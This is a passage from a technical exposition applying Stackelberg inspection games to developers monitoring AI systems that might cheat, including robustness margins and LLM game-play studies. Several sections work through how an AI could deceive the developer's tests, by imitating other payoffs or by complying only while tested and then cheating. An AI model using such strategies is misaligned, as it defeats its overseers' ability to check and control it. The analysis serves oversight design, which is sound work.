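The best evidence on how much such mistakes harm a planner comes from experiments with people. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) turned airport patrols into a computer game in which three pirates guard eight doors and a player tries to steal treasure from behind one of them. The screen showed both sides' payoffs for every door. One group of players saw no earlier rounds, a second saw 5, a third saw 20, and a fourth learned the exact probability of a guard at each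 door. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games and earned small cash rewards for points.

One of the pirates' strategies came from DOBSS, a program that calculates the strong Stackelberg equilibrium and was then in use at Los Angeles International Airport. Pita and colleagues compared it with their own program, COBRA, which drops two of DOBSS's assumptions. COBRA assumes that the player may choose any door whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and it optimizes the pirates' strategy against whichever of these doors is worst for them. It also allows for people's tendency to assume equal odds when they have little information. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how far the player's beliefs lean toward equal odds.

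In the first of four payoff tables, when players knew the exact probabilities, the pirates averaged −2.19 with DOBSS and −0.33 with one version of COBRA. DOBSS would have earned the pirates +0.39 if players had chosen the door it predicted, but only 12.5% of players chose a door at least that good for the pirates. Even a maximin strategy, which guaranteed the pirates at least −1.63, did better than DOBSS.

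These players could see the points and the probabilities, so hidden information can't explain the loss. But points are not quite payoffs in the technical sense. A player who disliked losing points more than they liked winning them might have avoided the door that earned the most points on average, and this would look the same as a mistake.

Pita and colleagues designed three of the four tables so that small deviations by the player would hurt the pirates. In the one where deviations hurt least, DOBSS did significantly better than every alternative when players knew the probabilities. A later version of COBRA averaged −1.35 on that table, against −1.5 for DOBSS, but the researchers tried that version because the earlier ones had done poorly. The fourth table was zero-sum, so a player's deviation could only help the pirates, and preparing for near-best responses changed nothing.

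The best settings were also hard to predict. In the three tables that were not zero-sum, a middle value of α worked better than α = 0, even though players who know the exact probabilities should not need to assume equal odds. This was possibly because people found the resulting patrol easier to reason about. A developer using this approach would need to choose α and ε through trials with the AI itself, and settings that suited people would be a poor starting point.

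### The risk of relying on mistakes

COBRA optimizes against the worst of several near-best responses. A planner can instead assume a particular pattern of mistakes and choose the strategy that does best against it. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) examines two ways of doing this when only the opponent is imperfect. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the planner's strategy is a best response to the opponent's imperfect play. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the planner commits to whichever strategy gives it the highest payoff, knowing that the opponent will respond imperfectly.

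In the quantal Nash equilibrium of the inspection game with λ = 10, the developer inspects at a rate of 0.29, the AI cheats one time in ninety, and the developer gets −1.11. In the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the developer commits to the rate of 0.36 from the first table above and gets −0.38, so committing is again better for the developer.

In this game, the developer also loses little by allowing for mistakes if the AI makes none. At a rate of 0.36, an AI that always chooses its best response complies, and the developer gets −0.36 instead of −0.2. The adjustment can be far riskier in other games, including this zero-sum example from Milec and colleagues, where the numbers are the developer's payoffs.

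| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer plays X | −4 | −5 | 8 | −4 |
| Developer plays Y | −5 | −4 | −4 | 8 |

Playing X and Y equally often guarantees the developer −4.5. Against a logit opponent with λ = 0.92, this strategy gets slightly more, about −4.484, because the opponent occasionally chooses C or D by mistake. Playing X 90% of the time raises the payoff to about −4.477, because D is then a smaller mistake and the opponent makes it more often. But an opponent that best-responds would choose B every time and hold the developer to −4.9, so the developer risks getting 0.4 less than the guaranteed payoff to gain about 0.007.

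The possible gains and losses are both greater in larger games. Milec and colleagues tested their algorithms on a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. They measured payoffs relative to what perfect play by both sides would give. A strategy close to the Nash equilibrium gained 1.19 against a logit opponent and could lose at most 0.12 to a perfect one. Their preferred alternative, computed against an opponent that sometimes errs and sometimes best-responds, gained 2.41 but could lose 3.85. On these figures, the Nash strategy does better on average if the chance of meeting a perfect opponent is above about 25%.

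A tuned strategy can also do worse than the Nash strategy against the opponent it was tuned for. Milec and colleagues prove that for any logit rule there is a zero-sum game in which this happens to the quantal Nash strategy, although it usually did better in their experiments. The opponents in these experiments followed formulas, so they made exactly the kind of mistakes the planner expected. A real opponent might make different kinds of mistakes, and it might also learn.

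### Do language models best-respond?

Language models usually choose their best response when a game is simple and the prompt gives little besides its payoffs. Cobben and colleagues gave models 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas without a story, and the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. Defecting is dominant in that game, so a model can choose correctly without predicting what the other player will do. In the same benchmark, the models cooperated more when the games were set in realistic scenarios, and showing them the payoffs explicitly made their choices more self-interested again.

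*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, chose an action that belongs to a Nash equilibrium in 99.5% of cases. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, did so in 94.1% of cases when prompted to reason step by step. The remaining models given the same kind of prompt scored between 73% and 82%, no better than the 64% to 85% scored by models that answered directly.

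However, this measure can't show whether a developer's strategy would work. Both cheating and complying belong to the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game, so a model that cheated every time would get a perfect score. The developer needs to know how often the model takes each action.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests those frequencies in a version of Matching Pennies with unequal payoffs. In equilibrium, the first player's frequencies should not respond to its own payoff. Six reasoning models, including versions of Gemini, Haiku and Gemma, all responded, with estimated slopes between 0.33 and 0.36 where the equilibrium predicts zero. The standard errors were about 0.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The logit model predicts such a response, but the models' errors may not fit the logit rule in other ways. Their behaviour was less uniform in the other role, where Haiku chose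 left in 19.4% of replies and Gemini never did in the same setting.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment that separates a model's beliefs about its opponent from its choice of action. Players request an amount and gain by slightly undercutting each other. Four models saw 30 past actions of an opponent that reasoned a fixed number of steps ahead. When the record was clear, the models could usually tell how many steps the opponent took and respond by reasoning one step further.

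The models failed at the two extremes. Against the deepest reasoner, they identified the opponent almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, the game's default, when the correct request was 50, the lowest allowed. They also correctly described an opponent that didn't reason strategically at all, but then reasoned several steps too far. Better information about the opponent would not have corrected either mistake, because the models had already identified the opponent. Similarly, an AI in the inspection game could know the inspection rate and still not act on it.

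Familiar games may also make models look better at this than they are. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on newly generated payoff tables, which it could not have memorised. A strategy counted as a success if its exploitability was below 0.10. On games with five to seven actions per player, the model's success rate was 2% before special training. Training on games with only two or three actions raised the rate to 61% when the model learned from solved examples, and to 37% on average when it learned from a score of its own answers. Models can therefore learn to compute equilibria, but a correct answer in a textbook game is weak evidence that they already do.

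### Same payoffs, different words

Under the logit rule, rewording a prompt should not change how often an AI picks each action if the payoffs stay the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that English prompts produced much more cooperation than Vietnamese ones in every model it tested, with gaps of up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o was very sensitive to language and Mistral was stable, while Claude stayed cooperative even when the prompt told it to be selfish.

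But small studies of wording can mislead. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku play a bluffing game under three descriptions of the same incentives. Its first version reported that two of the descriptions eliminated bluffing, but a later correction traced that result to an error in the analysis. The corrected bluffing rates still varied widely with the description, and differently for each model, but each condition had only ten games.

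A single λ estimated across wordings would hide any consistent behaviour within each wording. Suppose an AI always complied under one description of the game and always cheated under another. Its choices would look random on average, and a developer could wrongly treat the shift as noise and assign the AI a low λ. Yet raising the inspection rate might not change its behaviour under either description. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a benchmark built to test rewordings of one game, provides for fitting a logit model but reports no estimates.

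### Does greater capability make the assumption safe?

Several of these results suggest that mistakes will become rarer as models improve, and there is also a theoretical argument for this. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their choices come closer to best responses over time, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, even if no single choice is an exact best response. Predicting the other player's next action and responding to it is enough to approach an equilibrium of the single-round game.

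But the result doesn't predict how an AI will act the first time it faces a particular inspection policy. It also limits only how much a player could gain by switching, not how much the developer could lose from the AI's choice.

Greater capability doesn't always improve a model's predictions of others, either. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) tested how OpenAI models predict the outcomes of games under either reasonable or optimal play. The older o3 adjusted its predictions well to the kind of player described. GPT-5 had trouble predicting the less-than-rational results that people expect, and telling it to assume optimal play did not bring its predictions much closer to the optimal values. An AI with this weakness could misjudge an imperfect developer.

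Even if capability does raise λ, the λ needed for the AI to cheat less than once in a thousand times depends on the inspection rate. It is about 138 at a rate of 0.21, 28 at 0.25, and 1.7 if the developer always inspects. At a rate of exactly 0.2, no finite λ is enough.

Higher precision helps the developer only if it has estimated the AI's payoffs well. With the original payoffs and an inspection rate of 0.25, raising λ from 1 to 100 improves the developer's payoff from −34.2 to −0.25. But if the developer inspects at a rate of 0.2 and the AI's true gain from undetected cheating is 1.1, the developer's payoff is −42.8 when λ is 1, −56.8 when it is 10 and −82.2 when it is 100. Cheating has become slightly profitable, which a capable AI nearly always notices and a careless one often misses. As AI systems choose more precisely, the developer can worry less about their mistakes, but its own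 errors in estimating their payoffs do more harm.

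## Can the AI's payoffs be measured, and can the AI distort the measurement?

A developer can't look up an AI's payoffs, so it has to infer them from the AI's behavior or its answers to questions. Either method gives only part of the payoff table. If the developer's strategy depends on the result, the AI may also have a reason to behave differently while the developer is measuring.

### What choices reveal

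A single choice puts a limit on the ratio of the AI's loss from getting caught to its gain from undetected cheating. If the AI complies at an inspection rate of 0.3, the loss must be at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times the gain. If it cheats at a rate of 0.1, the loss is at most 9 times the gain. If the developer finds the exact rate p* at which the AI switches from cheating to complying, it knows the ratio exactly:

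loss / gain = (1 − p*)/p*,

which is 4 when p* is 0.2. This assumes that the AI best-responds, since carelessness can look like a different ratio. Choices can't show the scale of the payoffs, but the inspection rate doesn't depend on it.

An observer also can't infer from the AI's choices any part of its payoff that doesn't depend on its action. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) defines the commitments to which an action is a best response using only the differences between the follower's payoffs for that action and for its alternatives. Suppose every inspection delays the AI's work, which lowers its payoff by 3 whether it complied or cheated. Its payoff under inspection falls from 0 to −3 for complying and from −4 to −7 for cheating, but it still switches from cheating to complying at an inspection probability of 0.2.

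The AI's hidden loss of 3 from the delay each inspection causes matters once the AI has other options. Suppose it could disable the inspections and then cheat. Based on the AI's observed choices, the developer would conclude that this is worth 1 more per task to the AI than complying at an inspection rate of 0.2. The true difference is 1.6, because the AI also avoids an expected loss of 0.6 from delays. A penalty for tampering that looked sufficient could therefore be too small. Payoffs estimated from one decision may not predict what the AI will choose when its options are different.

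### Searching for the AI's switching point

A developer can find the best commitment without knowing the AI's payoffs in advance. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009), the leader commits to one strategy after another and observes the follower's response each time. In the inspection game, the only unknown is the inspection rate at which the AI switches its response, so the developer can find it by binary search. The developer tests the midpoint of the possible range, keeps the half that must contain the switch, and repeats. Ten tests narrow the range from a width of 1 to less than 0.001.

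Research on this problem usually counts the tests and assumes that the leader sees every response. In the inspection game, however, the developer learns whether the AI cheated only when it inspects, which takes an average of 1/p tasks at rate p. If the AI complies, the developer pays for one inspection, so the expected cost is 1. If the AI cheats, the expected cost is

(100 − 89p)/p,

because the AI also cheats on all the tasks that the developer accepts before the first inspection.

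| Rate tested | AI's response | Range that contains the switch | Expected cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complies | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | Complies | 0 to 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.125 | Cheats | 0.125 to 0.25 | 711 |
| 0.1875 | Cheats | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 444 |
| 0.219 | Complies | 0.1875 to 0.219 | 1 |

After two tests, the developer knows that a rate of 0.25 deters the AI. The other three tests let the developer lower the rate to 0.219, which saves about 0.03 per task. The developer would need about 37,000 tasks to recover the cost of those three tests.

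A developer can make the search cheaper by lowering the rate towards the switch in small steps, so that the AI cheats at only one of the rates tested. Starting from 0.25, tests at 0.23, 0.21 and 0.19 would cost about 439 in total and place the switch between 0.19 and 0.21. The developer could also run the search on tasks where undetected cheating does little harm. But the AI may gain less from cheating on those tasks, and it may behave differently in tests than in use.

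The search works only if the AI knows the current inspection rate and its payoffs stay the same throughout. If the AI sometimes makes mistakes, the developer has to test each rate many times. Letchford and colleagues also assume that the follower doesn't try to mislead the leader, either because a new follower arrives in each round or because the follower cares only about the current round. A developer that tests one AI system repeatedly can't assume that the AI won't try to mislead it.

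Some behaviour is too dangerous to learn from in this way. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, consider the method reasonable for routine security against smugglers but questionable against terrorists. A developer might likewise accept a few faked test results during a search, but not sabotage it couldn't reverse.

### Games with more actions

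With more than two actions, the developer has to find boundaries instead of a single switching point. For example, if it chooses among three kinds of inspection, its mixed strategies form a triangle. Each of the AI's actions is a best response in one part of this triangle, and these regions have straight edges. Letchford and colleagues find the edges as follows:

1. The leader tests random strategies until it has seen every response whose region is large enough to matter.
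2. It initially treats the whole triangle as the possible region of each response.
3. It picks a point that could belong to either of two regions and tests it. It then runs a binary search along the line from there to a known point with a different response, until it finds a place where the response switches.
4. It finds more switching points nearby, enough to determine the whole edge.
5. It trims the possible regions along this edge and returns to step 3, until no two regions overlap.

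The leader can then calculate its best strategy within each region and choose the best of these.

The number of tests is of the order of

F k log k + d k² L,

where d and k are the numbers of actions available to the leader and the follower, L is the number of bits of precision, and 1/F is the share of all strategies covered by the smallest region the leader wants to find. With ten actions each, 20 bits, and a smallest region of 1%, this is roughly 20,000 tests, ignoring constant factors. Small regions are the main difficulty, because a random test finds a region that covers a millionth of the strategies only about once in a million attempts. Letchford and colleagues suggest that an optimum in such a small region may be too unstable to use anyway.

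Blum and colleagues study security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker chooses one target. If each of 20 guards can protect one of two targets, there are over a million possible assignments. Blum and colleagues search over the probability that each target is protected, which requires only one number per target, instead of searching all mixtures of assignments. Their bound on the number of tests grows with n^6.5 for n targets, times a factor that depends on the required precision. For ten targets, n^6.5 already exceeds three million, so the bound is more useful for showing how the effort grows than for planning a search.

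The result requires that if the defender can make the attacker prefer a target, it can do so across a small range of protection probabilities. Without this condition, an attacker could choose the only harmless target at one exact set of probabilities and attack a very harmful target otherwise. No practical number of tests would find that exact set.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Peng and colleagues that, for any method, there are games in which the number of tests grows exponentially as both players get more actions. If either player's number of actions is fixed, the number of tests can grow polynomially. The 2019 algorithm assumed that the follower breaks ties in whatever way the search needs. The algorithm by Bacchiocchi and colleagues achieves polynomial growth without that assumption by testing points slightly inside a region instead of at its corners, where the follower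 can be indifferent. Similarly, a test at exactly 0.2 in the inspection game is uninformative because the AI is indifferent there and might take either action.

An AI may also have to guess the developer's strategy. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) covers leaders that can't observe exact best responses. It extends the search to approximate best responses, then adjusts the resulting strategy for errors in the follower's forecasts.

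### Asking language models what they prefer

A developer can also ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this for a list of 500 outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. They fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value plus random variation. The gap between two averages, relative to the variation, predicts how often the language model chooses one outcome over the other.

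If a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of payoffs could describe its preferences. Such cycles were rarer in more capable models, and their estimated probability was below 1% for the largest models. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, as the definition of a payoff requires. The fitted values also gave exchange rates, the same kind of quantity as the 4-to-1 ratio in the inspection game. These implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others.

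Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this way of measuring preferences in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also published in 2025. They found that the cultural values language models express changed considerably with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others. When they revisited the comparison of lives and let the model answer that it had no preference, the apparent ranking of countries mostly disappeared, which suggests that forcing a choice had made indifference look like a preference.

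The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers in one question format and different but equally consistent answers in another. An absence of cycles therefore doesn't show that the fitted values will predict behaviour elsewhere. Even a small difference between formats matters to the developer, because at the recommended rate the AI will cheat if its gain from cheating is 1.1 instead of 1. Another problem is that the model's answers usually have no consequences for it, unlike its choice to cheat or comply.

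### When it pays to imitate another type

If a developer bases its strategy on the AI's observed behaviour, the AI may benefit from behaving as if it had different payoffs. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models this possibility. The follower (here, the AI) has one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the leader (the developer) knows only how likely each type is. A follower can imitate another type, but it must do so consistently, even after the leader has chosen its strategy.

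In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The poacher loses 1 if caught. For a type A poacher, success is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while for type B it is worth 1 in either area. The two types are equally likely. Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected payoff of 0. Against type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time.

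Type A therefore has a reason to imitate type B. If it does, the ranger divides its time equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of 1. The ranger's payoff against type A falls from 0.5 to 0.

The ranger can protect itself by committing in advance to a policy, which specifies a strategy for each type the poacher may appear to be. In the example, the best policy is almost the same as before. If the poacher behaves like type B, the ranger patrols area 1 just over half the time, so a real type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, where it expects to lose, so it does better to behave truthfully.

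This change lowers the ranger's payoff against type B from 0 to about −0.005 but restores its payoff of 0.5 against type A. The ranger's average payoff is then 0.2475, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception or uses the best single patrol plan for both types.

Gan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, finding even a good approximation of the best policy is computationally intractable in general. The problem is tractable when the number of types is fixed, or with any number of types if the leader can randomize over outcomes and requires that no type benefits from imitating another.

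In their simulations of randomly generated games, a leader that ignored deception and trusted the follower's apparent type usually got almost as much as it would have got from a truthful follower. One explanation they give is that deception sometimes helps the leader too. For example, in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower that pretends to like mutual cooperation can reassure the leader enough that the leader cooperates, which makes both better off. The leader's losses from ignoring deception were larger when the players' interests were partly opposed than when those interests were almost unrelated or completely opposed, and the losses grew with the number of types. The players in an inspection game have partly opposed interests by design, so averages over random games are weak evidence that a developer can safely ignore deception.

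### How far consistent deception can go

An AI might be able to imitate any payoffs, not just those on a short list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower with this ability can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others. The follower's basic method is to respond as harmfully as possible to every strategy except the one it wants the leader to choose, which makes that strategy the leader's best choice.

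The follower's behaviour must still fit some set of payoffs, or the leader could detect the deception. For example, an AI that complied at an inspection rate of 0.1, cheated at 0.3 and complied again at 0.5 couldn't be best-responding with fixed payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues show that this requirement doesn't reduce what the follower can achieve, and that a follower who knows both sides' payoffs can calculate its best deception efficiently.

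The theorem implies that consistent deception can't help the AI in the original inspection game. To get more than 0, the AI would have to cheat while the developer inspected at a rate below 0.2. The developer would then get less than −82, which is below its maximin payoff of −11.

Deception can benefit the AI if undetected cheating does less harm to the developer. Suppose it gives the developer −5 instead of −100 and the other payoffs stay the same. A developer that knows the AI's payoffs still inspects at a rate of 0.2 and gets −0.2. But the AI can act as if it didn't mind getting caught, by cheating at every inspection rate the developer tests. Inspecting then seems worse than not inspecting, because it gives the developer −11 instead of −5. So the developer stops inspecting and gets −5, while the AI gets 1 per task instead of 0. The AI loses 4 each time it is caught during the tests, but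 it recovers this in four uninspected tasks.

The developer can counter this by committing, before any tests, to inspect at a rate of 0.2 regardless of the results. The table compares the developer's payoffs when the AI is equally likely to be deterrable (with the original payoffs) or undeterrable (it actually doesn't mind getting caught).

| Developer's policy | Payoff if the AI is deterrable | Payoff if the AI is undeterrable | Average |
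|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inspecting if the AI seems undeterrable | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Inspect at 0.2 whatever the tests show | −0.2 | −6.2 | −3.2 |

If the rate is fixed at 0.2, a deterrable AI gains nothing by pretending to be undeterrable, because it would have to keep cheating, which is worth 0 to it at that rate. At a rate of 0.21, it would lose by pretending. The fixed rate is better for the developer as long as the probability that the AI is undeterrable is below 80%.

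This works only if the developer can't abandon the policy once the AI appears undeterrable and inspections cost more than they save. The developer's best policy here is to ignore the AI's apparent type, whereas the ranger does better by responding to apparent type.

To deceive the developer in this way, the AI has to predict that the developer will stop inspecting. Chen, Deng and colleagues show in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) that a follower can learn the best deception without knowing the leader's payoffs in advance. The follower imitates different payoffs and observes how the leader responds, which takes only a polynomial number of attempts. Their model assumes that the leader thinks it is facing a new follower each time, as might happen on an online platform where one person can open many accounts. A developer that knows it is testing the same AI could notice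 the changes in its apparent payoffs.

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2019 result for security games. Under mild assumptions, the attacker's best deception is to make the game look zero-sum, which leaves the defender with only its maximin payoff. If this carried over to an AI, a developer that treated every apparently hostile system as wholly hostile would let a less hostile one gain the most it could from deception.

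### Deceiving only during the tests

The limit proved by Birmpas and colleagues applies only if the follower keeps imitating. An AI that stops imitating after the tests can leave the developer with less than its maximin payoff. Gan and colleagues mention this possibility as a subject for future work.

In the original inspection game, suppose the AI complies at inspection rates of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The developer concludes that 0.0625 is enough and settles on it. The AI then starts cheating, and inspections take an average of 16 tasks to catch it. By then the AI's expected total gain is 11 and the developer's expected loss is 1,511. If the AI had followed its true payoffs throughout the binary search described earlier, it would have gained only about 3.3, by cheating at 0.125 and 0.1875.

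The developer can make this deception less attractive by lowering the inspection rate slowly. Chen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, in which a patient leader can get truthful responses from a follower that values future payoffs less than current ones. Suppose the AI values each task 1% less than the one before. If it complies at 0.125 and the developer then inspects at a safe rate for about 120 tasks before trying 0.0625, the delayed gain of 11 is worth no more than an immediate gain of 3.3. An AI that valued all tasks equally would still wait, so the developer also has to estimate how patient the AI is.

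## How can a strategy be made to tolerate payoff errors, and what does that cost?

The developer can protect itself against small errors by inspecting more often than its estimates imply. At the recommended rate of 0.2, the AI cheats if its gain from undetected cheating, g, is even slightly above 1. At a rate of 0.25, cheating is worth 0.75g − 1 to the AI, so it complies as long as g is below 1.33. The extra inspections lower the developer's payoff by 0.05 per task.

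The higher rate also tolerates errors about the penalty. If the gain is 1, the AI complies at a rate of 0.25 as long as it loses more than 3 when caught, while at 0.2 it has to lose at least 4.

More generally, the AI's margin for complying at rate p is 5p − 1. If each of its payoffs could be wrong by up to ε, the margin has to be at least 2ε, so the developer needs a rate of

p = 0.2 + 0.4ε.

The loss from protection is therefore 0.4ε per task. Even always inspecting, which covers errors of up to 2 in every payoff, loses only 0.8 more than inspecting at the recommended rate.

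Whether a margin is worthwhile depends on how likely the error is. Moving from 0.2 to 0.25 saves the developer about 82 if the true gain is between 1 and 1.33, so the move is worthwhile if the probability of a gain in that range is above about one in 1,640.

A heavier penalty reduces the margin needed to tolerate a payoff error. If the AI lost 9 when caught instead of 4, the developer could deter it at a rate of 0.1, and tolerating a gain of 1.33 would require raising the rate by about 0.03 instead of 0.05. This helps only if the AI dislikes the heavier penalty as much as the developer thinks.

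### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, by Gan and colleagues, extends this idea to other games with a leader. It replaces the follower's best response with a δ-optimal response set, which contains every action whose expected payoff to the follower is less than δ below the best available. In a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff if the follower picks whichever action in this set is worst for the leader.

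The set includes only actions strictly less than δ below the best. If it also included actions exactly δ below the best, some games would have no optimal commitment, for the same reason that a weak Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist. With the strict inequality, Gan and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists in every game for any positive δ.

In the inspection game, cheating is not in the set if complying is better by at least δ. The developer therefore inspects at a rate of (1 + δ)/5, which is 0.25 when δ is 0.25.

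In other games, how much the leader gives up for protection depends on how strongly it can influence the follower. Gan and colleagues measure this influence with the inducibility gap, Δ. It is the largest number such that, for each follower action, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for the follower than every alternative by at least Δ.

If both players' payoffs run from 0 to 1, and δ is below Δ, robustness costs the leader at most

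δ/Δ

compared with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof constructs a strategy that achieves this:

1. Start with the leader's ordinary optimal commitment. The intended action is at least as good for the follower as any other, but it may only tie.
2. Take a second strategy that makes the intended action better than every alternative by at least Δ. The definition of Δ guarantees that one exists.
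3. Play the second strategy with probability δ/Δ and the first one otherwise. The intended action is now better by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, so it is the only δ-optimal response.
4. The leader still plays its original strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ. Since no payoff is below 0 or above 1, it can lose at most δ/Δ.

Applying the bound to the inspection game requires rescaling the AI's payoffs from the range −4 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which divides every difference by five. After rescaling, complying is better than cheating by at most 0.8, when the developer always inspects, and worse by at most 0.2, when the developer never inspects. The inducibility gap Δ is the smaller of the two, 0.2.

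For δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. The developer needs an inspection rate of 0.22, which lowers its payoff by 0.02 on the original scale, or by 0.0002 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The actual loss is therefore 1/500 of the bound.

The bound is so loose for two reasons. Δ depends on how easily the developer could induce cheating, which it never wants to do. Using the 0.8 for complying instead would reduce the bound to 0.025. The proof also allows for a second strategy that gives the leader its worst possible payoff. Here the second strategy can be to inspect everything, which loses the developer 1, compared with 100 for the worst outcome. A developer should therefore calculate the loss for its own game if it can. The general bound is more useful as a warning that protection may substantially reduce the leader's payoff when the leader has little influence over the follower.

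### One margin for several kinds of error

A robust equilibrium protects the leader when the follower chooses a slightly worse action, whatever the reason. Gan and colleagues prove that if each estimate of the follower's payoffs may be wrong by up to ε, and the follower may choose any δ-optimal response, the leader is safe planning for any (δ + 2ε)-optimal response.

In the inspection game, the developer can add these errors up in the AI's original payoffs. Suppose the following could all happen at once:

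- Each payoff estimate is wrong by up to 0.05, which can favour cheating by 0.1.
- The AI thinks the inspection rate is 0.01 lower than it is, which favours cheating by another 0.05.
- The AI may choose an action that looks worse to it by less than 0.1.

These add up to 0.25, so an inspection rate of 0.25 covers all of them.

A margin of this kind works only if the errors have a known limit. An AI that follows the logit rule with λ = 10 still cheats about 8% of the time at a rate of 0.25, because the rule allows large mistakes as well as small ones.

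An AI that observes the developer's strategy can also make errors that have no firm limit. Suppose the AI doesn't believe the announced inspection rate and estimates it from the last 25 tasks instead. If the true rate is 0.2, the AI has a 42% chance of seeing fewer than five inspections and concluding that cheating is worthwhile. At a true rate of 0.25, the chance is still 21%, though it falls to about 10% with a record of 100 tasks.

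*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers with such limited records and finds that the theoretically ideal commitment can perform poorly against them. In one example, the leader loses the whole benefit of commitment. In another, a short record helps the leader because the follower's random errors lead it to more favorable responses.

### When protection is expensive

The leader's robust payoff never rises as δ grows, and it never falls below the maximin payoff. In the inspection game, it falls slowly at first, from −0.2 to −1, as the developer inspects more often. Once δ passes 4 in the AI's original payoffs, the developer has to allow for an AI that cheats even when it is sure to get caught, and the payoff drops to the maximin payoff of −11.

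Gan and colleagues prove that such jumps can't happen when δ is below Δ but can when it is above. In one of their games, the follower's payoffs are tiny for most outcomes, so the leader has little influence over the follower. The leader's robust payoff falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as δ increases in small steps.

A developer sometimes needs a special robust strategy, because in some games neither the ordinary commitment nor maximin does nearly as well. One example is the game by Gan and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which the ordinary commitment falls 1/4 short of the best strategy. The names of the strategies are added here, and δ can be anything up to 1/2.

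| Leader's strategy | Follower picks A | Follower picks B | Follower picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Leader 1, follower 1/2 | Leader 1/4, follower 1/2 | Leader 0, follower 0 |
| Moderate | Leader 1/2, follower 1/2 | Leader 1/2, follower 1/2 | Leader 0, follower 0 |
| Cautious | Leader 1/4, follower 1/2 | Leader 1/4, follower 1/2 | Leader 1/4, follower 1/2 |

The ordinary commitment is the ambitious strategy, because the leader expects the follower to break the tie by picking A. If the follower picks B, the leader gets 1/4. The maximin choice is the cautious strategy, which protects the leader against C but also gives 1/4. However, the follower would lose 1/2 by picking C against the ambitious or moderate strategy. If the leader rules out C for that reason, the moderate strategy guarantees the leader 1/2.

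The δ/Δ bound doesn't apply to this game because A and B are always equally good for the follower. The leader can't make either one strictly better, so Δ is 0. No extra margin could make the ambitious strategy safe, so the leader has to use a different one.

Finding that plan can be hard in large games. Gan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a strategy whose guaranteed payoff is within 1/(2n) of the best, where n is the number of the follower's actions. No efficient method can do this for every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

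The proof uses a puzzle in which the solver is given a collection of three-item groups and must choose groups that together contain every item exactly once. Each group becomes one of the leader's actions. The payoffs make it a mistake to play any of these actions with a small but significant probability, so the leader has to decide which groups to include, which is as hard as solving the puzzle.

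The paper's exact method considers every set of responses that might be δ-optimal. With ten follower actions, it solves on the order of 100,000 linear programs, which is manageable, but with 40 it solves more than 10^15. The paper also gives a faster approximate method. If δ is well below Δ, the mixture from the proof of the bound is easy to calculate and already close to the best. The inspection game has only two responses, so it avoids this difficulty.

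More data about the payoffs helps in the same circumstances. Gan and colleagues consider a leader that can test any pair of actions and see both players' payoffs with noise. When δ is below Δ, collecting more samples can reduce the leader's shortfall. When δ is at least Δ, they show that for any number of samples there is a game in which every learning method has at least a one in three chance of falling short by 1/2 or more. A developer is worse off than this leader because it sees the AI's choices but not its payoffs.

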